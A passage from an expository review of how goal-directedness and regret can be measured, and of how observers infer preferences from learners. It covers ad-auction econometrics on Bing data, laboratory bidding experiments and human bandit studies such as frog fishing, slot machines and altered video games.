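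Once the evaluator fixes the utility function and the prior, Bayesian regret and the score in bits can't rank two people in opposite orders. A policy with less regret has more expected utility, so fewer policies do at least as well. The shortest of those policies is the same length or longer, so the person with less regret gets an equal or higher score in bits.

However, policies with very different regrets can get the same score. Someone who puts off trying B until day six has a Bayesian regret of 0.90 under even odds, against the explorer's 0.15. Suppose the explorer's policy is the shortest one with a regret of 0.90 or less, which is likely because it doesn't involve counting days. The procrastinator then gets exactly the explorer's score despite having six times the regret, because the bits measure how hard it is to find a policy at least as good as the one being scored.

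The agreement can break down when the formula chooses a separate goal and prior for each person. A gambler who follows an intricate system may lose a fortune but still get a high score for skilfully pursuing some goal the evaluator never considered. A regret score would keep the goal fixed as making money and record the loss. Neither goal-directed intelligence nor ADAM is much use in simple situations, because good and bad policies are all short. The explorer and the stayer would both score about zero on any realistic machine, although one loses ten times as much as the other.

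Nobody appears to have computed $g$ or ADAM for a human. Exact values can't be computed because no program can compute $K$ in general, and the formulas also require a person's complete policy. Kosoy listed as an open problem how hard it is to evaluate even the version that counts computation. For now, these formulas help clarify what it would mean for behaviour to reveal a goal, but they can't be used to grade anyone.

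### Measures that need a model of the world

Researchers can calculate a score if they are willing to specify the world first. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing $U$ predicts what it does. For a single decision with $n$ possible actions, their *maximum entropy goal-directedness* is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\big],$$

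where $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ under the model of noisy choice from the walk to lunch, with $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$. The maximum picks whichever $\beta$ predicts best. Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that does so 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19. Random movement scores zero, as does any behaviour that can't affect the goal. Rescaling the utilities changes nothing. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, although MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make such scores negative.

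The modeller has to specify how actions lead to outcomes, and the score depends on what the modeller leaves out. Suppose a modeller knows that B is bad, omits the person's uncertainty about it, and scores ten days of choices by the payments they bring. The stayer gets the maximum of 6.93 and the explorer only 3.68, because trying B counts as a lapse. This repeats the mistake of judging people by the known-world optimum. If the modeller instead treats B's quality as unknown, with even odds of good or bad, the explorer's policy is the unique optimum and gets 6.93. The measure can therefore allow for ignorance only if the modeller first supplies a prior.

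## Inferring what a person wants while they are still learning

The formulas for agency require either a person's whole policy or a full model of their situation. An observer usually has only a record of what the person did. Suppose the observer assumes only that the person's regret is small, or at least grows more slowly than time. This assumption allows the person to choose badly at first and doesn't specify how they learn. The observer can then infer some of what the person wants, but how much depends on what else the observer knows.

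### Watching a learner choose

In the setup used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a learner picks one of several options each day and receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1. An observer sees the choices but never the rewards, and each day estimates the reward of every option. The observer's total error is the sum of the daily errors.

They consider two kinds of learner. One is a no-regret learner, whose total regret after $T$ days is at most $f(T)$. The other chooses noisily, like the agent on the walk to lunch. It picks each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \hat R}$, where $\beta$ is fixed and $\hat R$ is its current estimate of that option's reward. Its estimates approach the true rewards over time, but its choices remain noisy.

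There are also three ways to measure the observer's error. The most lenient is the reward someone would lose by always taking the option the observer currently thinks best. A stricter measure compares the noisy choices that the estimated rewards would produce with those the true rewards would produce. The strictest compares the reward values themselves, option by option.

| What the observer must get right | No-regret learner | Converging noisy learner |
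|---|---|---|
| The best option | Possible: total loss at most $1 + f(T)$ | Open |
| The pattern of noisy choices | Impossible | Open |
| The reward values | Impossible | Possible, once the learner has tried every option |

"Impossible" means that for any estimation method, there is some no-regret learner for whom the observer's total error grows in proportion to time, so the average error does not shrink to zero.

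#### Copying the last choice

The positive result for the no-regret learner uses a simple method. The observer guesses on the first day, and on every later day predicts a reward of 1 for whatever the learner chose the day before and 0 for everything else. Someone who acted on these predictions would repeat the learner's choices one day late. They would lose at most 1 on the first day and after that no more than the learner lost, which gives the ceiling of $1 + f(T)$.

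In the bad environment of the A/B example, the explorer tries B once and then takes A for nine days. An observer who starts by guessing A would predict A, then B, then A for the remaining eight days, and would lose 0.3 by following those predictions. If the observer watched the stayer in the good environment, the method would recommend A every day and lose 0.3 each time. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because the stayer's regret grows in proportion to time.

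Abdel Sadek and colleagues state a similar ceiling, the number of situations plus $f(T)$, for learners whose actions also change the situation they are in. The observer copies what the learner last did in the same situation. They give only a one-line argument for this version, which less obviously works because a copied action could lead the observer to situations that the learner was no longer in.

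Knowing someone's favourite option is not much use when it isn't available. The film recommender in the paper could learn that a user likes thrillers best without learning whether to offer a comedy or a documentary when there are no thrillers left.

#### Why the rest stays hidden

Suppose there are two options and the learner picks the first one every day. In one possible world both options have a reward of 0.5, and in another the first has a reward of 1 and the second 0. The learner has no regret in either world and behaves identically in both, so the observer must make the same estimates.

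The two sets of rewards can be drawn as the points (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) on a plane, about 0.71 apart. The distances from the observer's estimate to these two points always add up to at least 0.71. Over $T$ days, the total errors in the two worlds therefore add up to at least $0.71T$, so the observer's total error is at least $0.35T$ in one of them. More data doesn't help, because every further day looks the same.

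The two worlds would also produce different patterns of noisy choice, so the intermediate measure fails for the same reason. Once a person has settled on a favourite, their choices no longer show whether the alternatives are nearly as good or unbearable.

#### What mistakes reveal

The noisy learner goes on making mistakes, and this helps the observer. In the good environment B pays 0.3 more than A. If $\beta$ is 4, a learner who has found this out picks B about 77 per cent of the time and A 23 per cent. The observer counts the choices and inverts the formula:

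$$\frac{1}{4}\ln\frac{0.77}{0.23} \approx 0.3.$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse this method. It recovers only the differences between rewards, so they fix the sum of the rewards in advance. If the learner's total error grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the observer's grows only slightly faster, like $\sqrt{T\log T}$. But the upper bound on the observer's error leaves out the days before the learner has tried every option, and it becomes very high if the learner rarely picks some option. For example, someone with a hundred options who almost never picks the worst one will reveal little about that option for a long time.

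The observer must also know $\beta$. A learner with a $\beta$ of 2 for whom B is better by 0.6 would make the same choices, so the observer can't tell whether a person has a strong preference but chooses carelessly, or has a weaker preference and chooses carefully. A regret score has to separate reliability from strength of preference.

In this case, the result is better for the less competent learner. Someone who keeps picking A 23 per cent of the time loses about 0.07 a day forever, so they are not a no-regret learner, even though they know the rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't capture the limits on human reasoning, since the learner in it estimates rewards more and more accurately but keeps choosing as badly as before.

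Two conjectures remain open. The first is that, for the noisy learner, some method keeps the total error in predicted choices to the order of $\beta\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|T}$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of options. The second is that a similar upper bound, also growing as $\sqrt{T}$, holds when actions change the situation. Proving either would also settle the corresponding question about the best option. It is also unknown whether the existing upper bounds can be lowered, whether the results extend to rewards that vary by chance, and what an observer would gain by influencing the learner's choices.

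### What a prior over environments would change

The learner in these results is uncertain about rewards. The user of the film recommender knows how to play a film but not which ones they will enjoy, so the reward function represents both what they want and what they have yet to discover. Their situation differs from that of a patient who knows they want to be well but doesn't know which doctor is good.

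Regret here also refers only to the true environment, so the learner who always picks the first option counts as no-regret simply because that option happens to be best.

Suppose the observer instead assumes that the learner has low Bayesian regret under some prior. The copying method's total loss in each environment is still at most 1 plus the learner's regret there, so its average loss under the prior is at most 1 plus the learner's Bayesian regret. But the impossibility proof no longer applies as it stands. If the prior makes it equally likely that either option is better by a given amount, someone who always picks the first loses half that amount per day on average. Low Bayesian regret rules out such a person, and the observer can assume that the learner has tried both options.

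Even so, the observer may learn very little from a trial. Suppose that B's daily reward is fixed but could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A sensible person with a long horizon tries B once and goes back to A if the reward is less than 0.5. An observer who sees the person go back knows that B is worse than A but can't tell whether its reward is 0.1 or 0.4. In the original example, where B's reward is either 0.2 or 0.8, the same observation would show that it is 0.2. How much the observer learns from low regret therefore depends on which environments the prior allows.

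### Estimating what a click is worth

Economists had already used low regret to estimate how much a click is worth to an advertiser. When someone searches the web, the search engine instantly auctions the advertising spaces beside the results. Advertisers bid an amount per click, and the search engine receives these bids but not the value each advertiser places on a click. The usual way to estimate this value is to assume an *equilibrium*, in which every advertiser's bid is already the best reply to everyone else's.

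Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, argue that this is unrealistic in a market where advertisers keep adding and removing advertisements and the platform keeps running experiments. They assume only that the advertiser's regret is small. They measure regret against the best single bid the advertiser could have made throughout, given what the others in fact bid. This benchmark is weaker than the known-world optimum, and an advertiser who varies their bids cleverly can beat it and have negative regret.

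Let $v$ be the value of a click. For any alternative bid $b'$, let $\Delta P(b')$ be the change in the average number of clicks per auction if the advertiser had always bid $b'$, and $\Delta C(b')$ the change in average cost. An average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ means that, for every alternative bid,

$$v\,\Delta P(b') \le \Delta C(b') + \varepsilon.$$

Each bid that would have brought more clicks sets an upper limit on $v$, and each bid that would have brought fewer sets a lower limit. If clicks were worth more than an upper limit, the advertiser should have bid higher.

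Suppose a higher bid would have brought an advertiser 0.1 more clicks per auction and cost 0.04 more, while a lower bid would have brought 0.05 fewer clicks and cost 0.015 less. If the advertiser has no regret, a click is worth at most 0.04/0.1 = 0.4 and at least 0.015/0.05 = 0.3. If the advertiser may have a regret of up to 0.01, the upper limit rises to 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 and the lower limit falls to 0.005/0.05 = 0.1. The lower limit moves further because the same regret is divided by a smaller change in clicks.

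Sometimes no value is consistent with zero regret. If the lower bid would have saved 0.025 instead of 0.015, zero regret would require a click to be worth both at least 0.5 and at most 0.4. The smallest regret consistent with any value is about 0.0033, which implies a value of about 0.43. The behaviour alone then shows that the advertiser could have done better, whatever a click is worth to them.

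This succeeds because the search engine has much more information than the observer in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' setting, where they prove that estimation must fail. Their observer has to estimate a separate reward for every option, and the reward of an option that nobody picks could be almost anything. The search engine can calculate how many clicks any other bid would have brought and what it would have cost. The only unknown is the value of a click, so even bids the advertiser never made help to determine it.

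The weaker assumption also requires hardly any more data. Nekipelov and colleagues show that, under fairly mild conditions on how clicks and costs vary with the bid, the error in the estimated set of possible values and regrets shrinks like $(\log N/N)^{1/3}$, where $N$ is the number of sampled auctions. The corresponding rate for a method that assumes equilibrium is $N^{-1/3}$.

#### A week of bids on Bing

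Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to nine advertisers' accounts on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, over one week. All nine were in the same industry and changed their bids often, some several times an hour, which suggests that software was doing the bidding. Each account contained many listings (individual advertisements with their own bids), and for each listing the researchers found the value per click that minimized the advertiser's regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

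In a typical account, the advertiser bid about 60 per cent of the estimated value on average. Bidding below value can be sensible in this kind of auction, because a slightly worse position may be much cheaper. About 30 per cent of listings had a possible value at which the regret was practically zero or negative. For the rest, the smallest possible regret was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40 per cent.

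The researchers suggest that the listings with higher regret were still in a learning phase. The bid on one of them rose during the week, which might have been an experiment. But high regret could equally mean that the advertiser was bidding badly, or that the value of a click changed partway through the week, although the method assumes it stays constant. The 60 per cent figure depends on the same assumptions, and nobody outside the companies knew what a click was worth to them.

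*Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (2020) reports strong evidence from a real search-advertising market that bidders value having their advertisements seen, not just clicked. This raises a further doubt about the value that the method estimates, because an observer who ignores the value of being seen will count some of it as value per click. The paper also points out that predicting a bidder's next bid requires knowing both what they want and how they adjust their bids to what has happened.

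### Testing the method on people with known values

Checking such estimates requires knowing the true values. Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, could do this with data from their earlier laboratory experiment, which had 120 participants in 24 groups of five. Each group competed for five advertising positions in 1,500 auctions, one every second for 25 minutes, and participants could change their bids at any time. The positions had click rates from 2 to 38 per cent. The researchers randomly assigned the members of each group values of 21, 27, 33, 39 and 45 coins per click, and paid participants partly according to their final balance.

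Half the groups played under the *generalised second-price* rule common in search advertising, where an advertiser pays roughly the lowest bid that would have kept their position. The other half played under the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* rule, which sets prices so that bidding one's true value is always best. In each half, some groups knew what a click was worth to them, and the others had to work it out from their earnings.

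The participants never settled into an equilibrium. They changed their bids more and more often, even when they knew their value and honest bidding was the best strategy. But their regret fell as they gained experience. In the second half of the game they lost between 10 and 20 per cent of what the best fixed bid would have earned, depending on the version. None of the 60 participants under the second-price rule beat the best fixed bid.

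#### Regret depended on the role

Losses varied widely around the averages. Participants with the most valuable clicks lost less than 6 per cent, while those with the least valuable lost more than half. The best strategy for the second group was to settle for a poor position, but Nisan and Noti think they found this frustrating and kept trying to win. The percentages exaggerate the difference somewhat because this group had less to earn, but it also lost somewhat more in coins.

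Because the researchers assigned the values at random, the difference can't be due to education, ability or any other trait of the participants. Someone who bid badly with a value of 21 might have bid well with a value of 45. A regret score from a single session would therefore partly reflect the value the person was assigned. To compare two participants fairly, an evaluator would have to average each one's regret over all five values, but each person in this experiment played only one.

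#### Mistaking bad bidding for desire

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, estimates that assumed minimal regret had a typical error of 23.37 per cent of the true value. Taking each participant's average bid, as the equilibrium assumption suggests, gave 23.38 per cent. Under the second-price rule, the regret-based error was 25.5 per cent, against 28.9 and 30.6 per cent for two equilibrium-based methods, and only the difference from the 30.6 per cent method was statistically significant. Assuming minimal regret, which is weaker than assuming equilibrium, therefore did not reduce accuracy, but none of the methods was very accurate.

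The errors were largest for the participants with the most regret. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, the errors were around 40 per cent for participants with the lowest value and 13 per cent for those with the highest. Under the second-price rule, the regret-based method overestimated the lowest value by 37 per cent on average. Participants bid too much for clicks that were worth little to them, so a method that assumes low regret overestimates how much they wanted the clicks. An observer who overestimates someone's competence will misjudge their goals in the same way.

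#### Quantal regret

Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, improved the estimates by allowing for imperfect play. They still assume that people tend towards low regret, but instead of picking the single value that makes regret smallest, they take an average over all possible values $v$ and give less weight to those that imply more regret:

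$$\hat v = \frac{\sum_v p(v)\,e^{-\lambda\,\mathrm{regret}(v)}\,v}{\sum_v p(v)\,e^{-\lambda\,\mathrm{regret}(v)}}.$$

Here $p(v)$ is the observer's prior over what a click might be worth, not a prior over environments. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the observer believes that people avoid regret. If $\lambda$ is zero, the observer ignores the person's behaviour and estimates the prior average. As $\lambda$ grows, the estimate approaches the value with the least regret.

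A laboratory game from a study by Selten and Chmura illustrates this. One player chooses Up or Down while another chooses Left or Right. Down pays the first player 9 if the other goes Left and 10 if the other goes Right. Up pays an unknown amount $x$ if the other goes Left and nothing if the other goes Right. In one session, the other players went Left 68 per cent of the time, and the first players chose Up only 11 per cent of the time.

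The equilibrium-based estimate of $x$ is 13.7. Among whole numbers, 13 gives the least regret, at 0.12 a round. Regret changes much faster above 13 than below it. If $x$ were 16, the first players would have lost 1.47 a round by not always choosing Up. If it were 10, they would have lost only 0.33 a round by not always choosing Down, which is an easy mistake to make. The weighted average with $\lambda = 3$ is about 10.2, close to the true value of 10.

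The method also did better overall, with a typical error of 2.29 in 108 sessions of such games, compared with 3.41 for the equilibrium method and 3.25 for the least-regret method. The table gives the typical errors in the advertising experiment, in coins. Its last row gives the error from ignoring the bids and guessing the middle value, 33, for everybody.

| Method | Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule | Second-price rule |
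|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium-based | 6.46 | 9.73 and 9.87 |
| Least regret | 6.26 | 8.02 |
| Quantal regret | 4.22 | 5.09 |
| Guess 33 every time | 8.49 | 8.49 |

Under the second-price rule, both equilibrium-based methods did worse than the constant guess, the least-regret method did only slightly better, and quantal regret did clearly better. Part of quantal regret's advantage probably comes from the averaging, which pulls extreme estimates towards the middle of the range the observer considers possible. Nisan and Noti found that the method still worked well with a much wider range, though it then needed a higher $\lambda$. In one variant of the games, where the observer knew that one player's gain was the other's loss and pooled both players' data, the least-regret method did best.

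The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the probability of a person's whole sequence of choices falls exponentially with its regret. Nisan and Noti also have to assume that a normalising constant is the same for every possible value. They use this assumption to express ignorance, and admit that it isn't a reasonable model of the world. The main evidence for the method is therefore its accuracy in these two experiments.

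### Learning from someone's exploration

In all these methods, early exploration is mostly a nuisance. Nisan and Noti, for example, discard the first half of the game. Other researchers have tried to use early exploration, reasoning that how people search shows what they are finding.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that helps someone who is still discovering their own preferences. Each round, the person asks for an option, and the robot can provide it or choose another. Only the person sees the reward. The rewards are drawn from a prior at the start, so this work, unlike the 2026 results, averages over environments.

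The most competent learners aren't always the easiest to help. Suppose every reward is either 0 or 1, and a person repeats an option after a 1 and switches after a 0. Alone, this person never stops trying bad options, so their regret grows in proportion to time. But a robot that receives the person's requests can infer the last reward from each one, and can use these rewards to choose as well as the best possible learner. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this person's regret with help was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided learner.

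Chan and colleagues also had a program infer the rewards from five choices by a simulated learner. When the program ignored learning and assumed that the learner already knew the rewards but made occasional mistakes, its estimates were less accurate than its prior for three of the five kinds of learner. A robot that made the same false assumption usually left people worse off than having no robot.

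*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) likewise reports that treating a learner's behaviour as fixed is harmful. It adds that people can reveal more while they are learning than afterwards, because goals that lead to the same settled behaviour sometimes produce different behaviour during learning. For example, if the learner who always picks the first option had spent a month trying the second before giving it up, the observer could infer that the two were hard to tell apart.

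Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, proved this for learners who follow an *upper-confidence* rule. Such a learner scores each option by adding its average payoff so far to a bonus that shrinks as the learner tries it more often, and always picks the option with the highest score. This keeps the scores roughly equal, so an option with a low average payoff must have a large bonus, which means the learner can't have tried it often.

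In a common version of the rule, the bonus is $\sqrt{2\ln T/n}$ after $n$ trials. Suppose someone picks one option 9,800 times and the other 200 times over 10,000 days. The options' bonuses are then about 0.04 and 0.30, so an observer can infer, without seeing any payoffs, that the average payoffs differ by about 0.26.

Guo and colleagues prove that for such learners an observer's estimates can approach the true rewards as the data accumulate. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which covers every no-regret learner, including one who picks the best option by luck and never tries another. They also prove that the less a learner of any kind explores, the less precisely anyone can estimate the rewards. Exploring increases regret, so a person can learn with so little regret that others can't tell what they like.

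Related work studies software that learns by making small adjustments to its policy. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees the learner's successive policies and looks for the reward that would explain each change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) first estimates the policies from behaviour, so the observer does not need to see them directly. It reports success on simple route-planning problems. People may not learn by similar adjustments, so it is hard to say how much either method would reveal about a person.

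All these methods need a model of how the person learns, and the evidence is mixed on how accurate that model must be. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* reports that a model of roughly the right kind of learner is usually enough, even with the wrong settings. Chan and colleagues compared quite different learning rules and found larger problems. One of their simulated learners usually picked whatever had given the best rewards so far and occasionally picked at random. It benefited from a robot that had trained with exactly that rule, but did worse than alone with robots trained for any of the other four rules. All the learners in the study were programs, and Chan and colleagues call for research into the rules that people follow.

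## What experiments show about people's learning and assumptions

Psychologists have watched people play bandit games since the 1950s, and they often find that players do worse than an ideal learner. Players abandon options they have hardly tried, or keep choosing options they should have given up. But an ideal learner has to start from some prior, and the experimenter usually gives it an accurate description of the task. Török, Nagy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Tracking the contribution of inductive bias to individualised internal models* that people generally don't know the correct description and rely on an approximation that they revise as they learn. Several research groups have therefore asked how much of the apparent incompetence disappears when they model players as starting from different assumptions.

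### Fishing for frogs

In *A Bayesian analysis of human decision-making on bandit problems* (Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers, 2008), 451 people at the University of Amsterdam played a fishing game. Each game had four ponds and 15 tries, and on each try the player either caught a frog or didn't. Everyone played the same 20 games in a random order. The researchers drew each pond's fixed chance of yielding a frog from the Beta(2,2) distribution, which has an average of 0.5 and favours middling values.

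The 20 games are a sample from the distribution, which can serve as a reference prior. Someone who knew the ponds would catch an average of 11.0 frogs a game over all the games the distribution could produce, compared with 7.5 for someone who chose at random. The players' catches lay between those of an ideal learner and those of someone choosing at random, and overlapped considerably with both.

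Steyvers and colleagues also calculated what the best choice would have yielded at each point the players reached. The total was close to what an ideal learner earns from the start. The typical player therefore made many small, recoverable mistakes rather than one disastrous early one.

The researchers let the prior vary to allow for players' own assumptions. A Beta($\alpha,\beta$) prior is equivalent to having already seen $\alpha$ frogs and $\beta$ failures at every pond. In one example, a player has two of ten tries left. The table adds the estimates an optimist with a Beta(4,1) prior and a pessimist with a Beta(1,4) prior would make from the same record.

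| Pond | Record so far | Optimist's estimate | Pessimist's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never tried | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 frog in 2 tries | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 2 frogs in 5 tries | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 4 | No frog in 1 try | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The optimist should try pond 1 and the pessimist should go back to pond 3. Pond 1 is the best choice under the true Beta(2,2) prior, so an evaluator who used only that prior would judge that the pessimist played badly.

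The researchers then compared four explanations of each person's choices. The person might be guessing, staying at a pond after catching a frog and leaving after a failure, choosing the pond with the best record so far, or playing optimally, with occasional slips, under a Beta prior of their own. The stay-or-leave rule best described about half the players. Most of the others were split fairly evenly between choosing the pond with the best record and playing optimally under their own prior.

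Assuming that players had a different prior best explained the behavior of only about a quarter of them. Within that quarter, assumptions about the average pond varied widely, and most of these players were less certain of their assumptions than the true distribution warranted.

Everyone faced the same ponds, so ranking players by their expected catch is the same as ranking them by regret. Expected catch had a correlation of only 0.04 with general intelligence. The correlation was 0.13 for the evidence that a player was playing optimally under some prior rather than guessing, and −0.18 for the error in the player's assumed average catch rate. The last two correlations suggest that separating beliefs from planning can reveal differences that total regret over 20 short games misses. But they are weak and come from a table of 192 correlations, and Steyvers and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

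### Acting as if the ponds change

Players were told that each pond's catch rate stayed the same throughout a game. Zhang and Yu's *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning* (2013) reanalysed the same data and found that people chose as if the rates could change. In the best-fitting model, a player believes that each pond has a 19 per cent chance of getting a new rate at every try.

Someone who believes that ponds change discounts old evidence. If they think a pond's rate is 0.30 above average and then leave it alone, five tries later they will estimate it at only 0.10 above average. Likewise, a pond that failed early will gradually seem worth another try. Returning to it is reasonable if ponds do change, but it often wastes a try in the researchers' game.

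In the model, the player weighs the immediate catch against what the next try could teach them, as if it were the last try they would use to gather information. To test the model, Zhang and Yu repeatedly withheld one game per person, fitted the model to the other 19 and predicted the choices in the withheld game.

The evidence that people believed in change was uneven. Allowing for change improved this planning rule's predictions, but the improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). The improvement wasn't significant for a fully optimal planner, and it was clear only for a cruder rule that picks the best-looking pond except for occasional random tries. When Zhang and Yu fitted the settings separately for each person, the cruder rule predicted choices almost as well as their preferred rule.

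Poor memory could also make people neglect old results, but Zhang and Yu favour the explanation that the neglect is a way of coping with a changing world. The experiment gives their view some support, because the screen showed every pond's full tally of successes and failures throughout the game. Players didn't have to remember the totals, although they may not have looked at them.

Neither explanation changes how many frogs the players lost. If they believed conditions could change, part of their regret came from that false belief, which the instructions had contradicted. But outside the laboratory, restaurants get new chefs and jobs get new managers. An evaluator whose reference prior includes many such changes might count the same habit as a strength.

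### Slot machines with a hidden link

In *Structure Learning in Human Sequential Decision-Making* (Acuña and Schrater, 2010), 16 volunteers played 32 pairs of slot machines, making 33,904 choices in total. In one "game room" the two machines in each pair were independent, while in the other they were linked so that whenever one would have paid, the other would not. The researchers didn't tell the players about the link.

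Acuña and Schrater illustrate the difference with two examples from sport. If a tennis opponent has to guess which side a serve will go to, a server who fails on the left learns that serving to the right would have worked. But someone who throws a ball at one of two targets and misses learns little about how hard the other is to hit, so the thrower, unlike the server, has to experiment with both options.

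Suppose the left machine paid on its only try and the right machine paid on five of eight tries. If a player starts out considering every payout rate equally likely and thinks the machines are independent, they estimate a rate of 0.67 for the left and 0.60 for the right. They should play the left machine, which they also know less about. If the player instead thinks the machines are linked, and counts each result on one machine as the opposite result on the other, they estimate 0.45 for the left and 0.55 for the right, so they should play the right machine.

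An evaluator who assumes that everyone knows the machines are independent will conclude that the second player explores too little. Simulations in Acuña and Schrater's earlier conference paper of the same title show that uncertainty about the link can also make an ideal learner seem to explore too much. Trying the apparently worse machine may be worthwhile when it helps the learner find out whether the machines are linked.

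Acuña and Schrater compared the players with an ideal learner that starts out unsure about the link and works it out from the payouts. This learner predicted people's choices better than ideal learners that assumed one kind of machine or the other from the start. It also did better than a standard learning algorithm with five settings that the researchers could adjust for each player. When it disagreed with both of the other ideal learners, it correctly predicted nearly all of people's choices.

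It explained most cases where people seemed to explore too little, but did poorly on those where they seemed to explore too much. None of the models could explain 9.4 per cent of choices, mostly those where a player stuck with the worse machine despite the evidence. The conference paper also acknowledges that people did less well than the ideal learner, and suggests that they had limited memories or were considering more complicated kinds of link.

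These players had no good reason to assume independence. If the reference prior includes both kinds of machine, what they lost while finding out which kind they had counts as part of the loss due to ignorance. The frog-fishers' belief in change is harder to excuse, because their instructions contradicted it.

Similar differences in understanding may explain why children and adults explore differently. Harhen (2026), in *Structure inference in complex environments improves from childhood to adulthood*, compared children, adolescents and adults in a game where players collect rewards from one patch until they decide to move on. Younger players left patches sooner and so saw more of the environment. Computer modelling traced this to differences in how participants understood the environment's structure. An evaluator who saw only the early departures might have attributed them to impatience.

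### More squares than choices

Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2014), in *Modeling Human Decision Making in Generalized Gaussian Multiarmed Bandits*, measured how regret grows. In their task, 326 players each made 90 choices from a ten-by-ten grid of squares. The average square gave 30 points and the best about 60, and rewards varied randomly by up to five points either way.

The researchers plotted each player's total regret against the number of choices and found the curve that fitted best. For 59.2 per cent of players it was a straight line, so they were still losing points at the same rate at the end. For 21.5 per cent it was a logarithmic curve, and for the remaining 19.3 per cent a power curve. Logarithmic growth is the slowest that a learner without useful prior information can achieve in the long run when the payoffs stay fixed. The earlier $\sqrt{T}$ limit is higher because it allows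 for the hardest possible payoffs at each horizon.

Average regret across all participants grew roughly as $t^{0.9}$, where $t$ is the number of choices. Doubling the number of choices therefore multiplied regret by about 1.87, only slightly less than the factor of 2 expected for someone who learned nothing.

But the task was very hard for anyone without useful assumptions, because there were more squares than choices. With 100 squares and 90 choices, the general ceiling of $C\sqrt{KT}$ is about 95 even if $C$ is 1. On the scale used for that ceiling, the most anyone could lose in 90 choices is 90, so the ceiling guarantees nothing here.

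The players who did well must have found or guessed a pattern. The average payoff depended only on the column. A player who assumed this could have tried one square in each of the ten columns, losing about 300 points in total, and then stayed in or near the best column. Trying a new square every time would have lost about 2,700 points.

The researchers gave players no specific information about the pattern, and the practice rounds were misleading. In those rounds, every square averaged zero points except for a single peak of 100 in the centre. A player who expected the real task to look the same would have started it with a bad prior.

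Reverdy and colleagues also built a simulated learner that can produce both straight and logarithmic regret curves, depending on its prior and how randomly it chooses. In their straight-line example, the learner correctly expects an average of 30 points but assumes that neighbouring squares are unrelated, so it keeps exploring most of the grid. An unhelpful prior could therefore have caused the poor scores. But the simulation reproduces the shape of the curve, not any particular person's choices, and a careless player could also have produced a straight line.

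### The same video game in disguise

Researchers can study people's assumptions without estimating them, by making them useless and seeing what happens. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which a character must climb ladders, avoid enemies and spikes, collect a key and reach a door. They told players to finish quickly but didn't explain the goal. They then altered the game in various ways and recruited 120 new players for each version.

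| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background hides which surfaces support the player | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice creams for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As above with hidden surfaces, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
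| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues removed | about 20 | about 40 |

Rotating the game so that gravity pulled sideways, or reversing the arrow keys, raised the average time to about three minutes. The true gap between the first and last rows of the table may be larger than it looks, because many people gave up on the last version and those who finished were probably more skilled or persistent than average. The researchers had to raise the payment for that version from $1 to $2.25 to keep players going.

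The players' routes suggest how the pictures helped. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first.

To check whether the altered screens were just harder to see, Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning program, which had no prior knowledge of keys or ladders, on altered versions of a simpler game. Removing the meaning of the objects, disguising where they were or hiding the usable surfaces did not significantly affect the program's performance. But it needed nearly twice as many moves when each platform and ladder looked different. The researchers attribute this to an assumption built into the program that things that look alike are alike.

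The original game and the version without visual cues have the same rules, rewards and shortest route. Someone who knew the rules could finish both equally fast, so nearly all the extra time comes from discovering them. An evaluator who weighted the two versions equally would get an average completion time of 10.9 minutes, six times the figure for the original alone. A claim that a player is good at unfamiliar games therefore needs to specify which ones count.

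The same assumptions can also hurt performance. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess and assumed that the princess was the goal, which is sensible for most games of this kind. They went straight to her, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

Each person could play only one version, because the puzzle would no longer be new to them the second time. The experiment can therefore estimate how a population would do across several environments, but not an individual's average. Someone who finished the original version quickly may have been a good explorer or may have already played many similar games.

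### Whether a fitted prior can excuse anything

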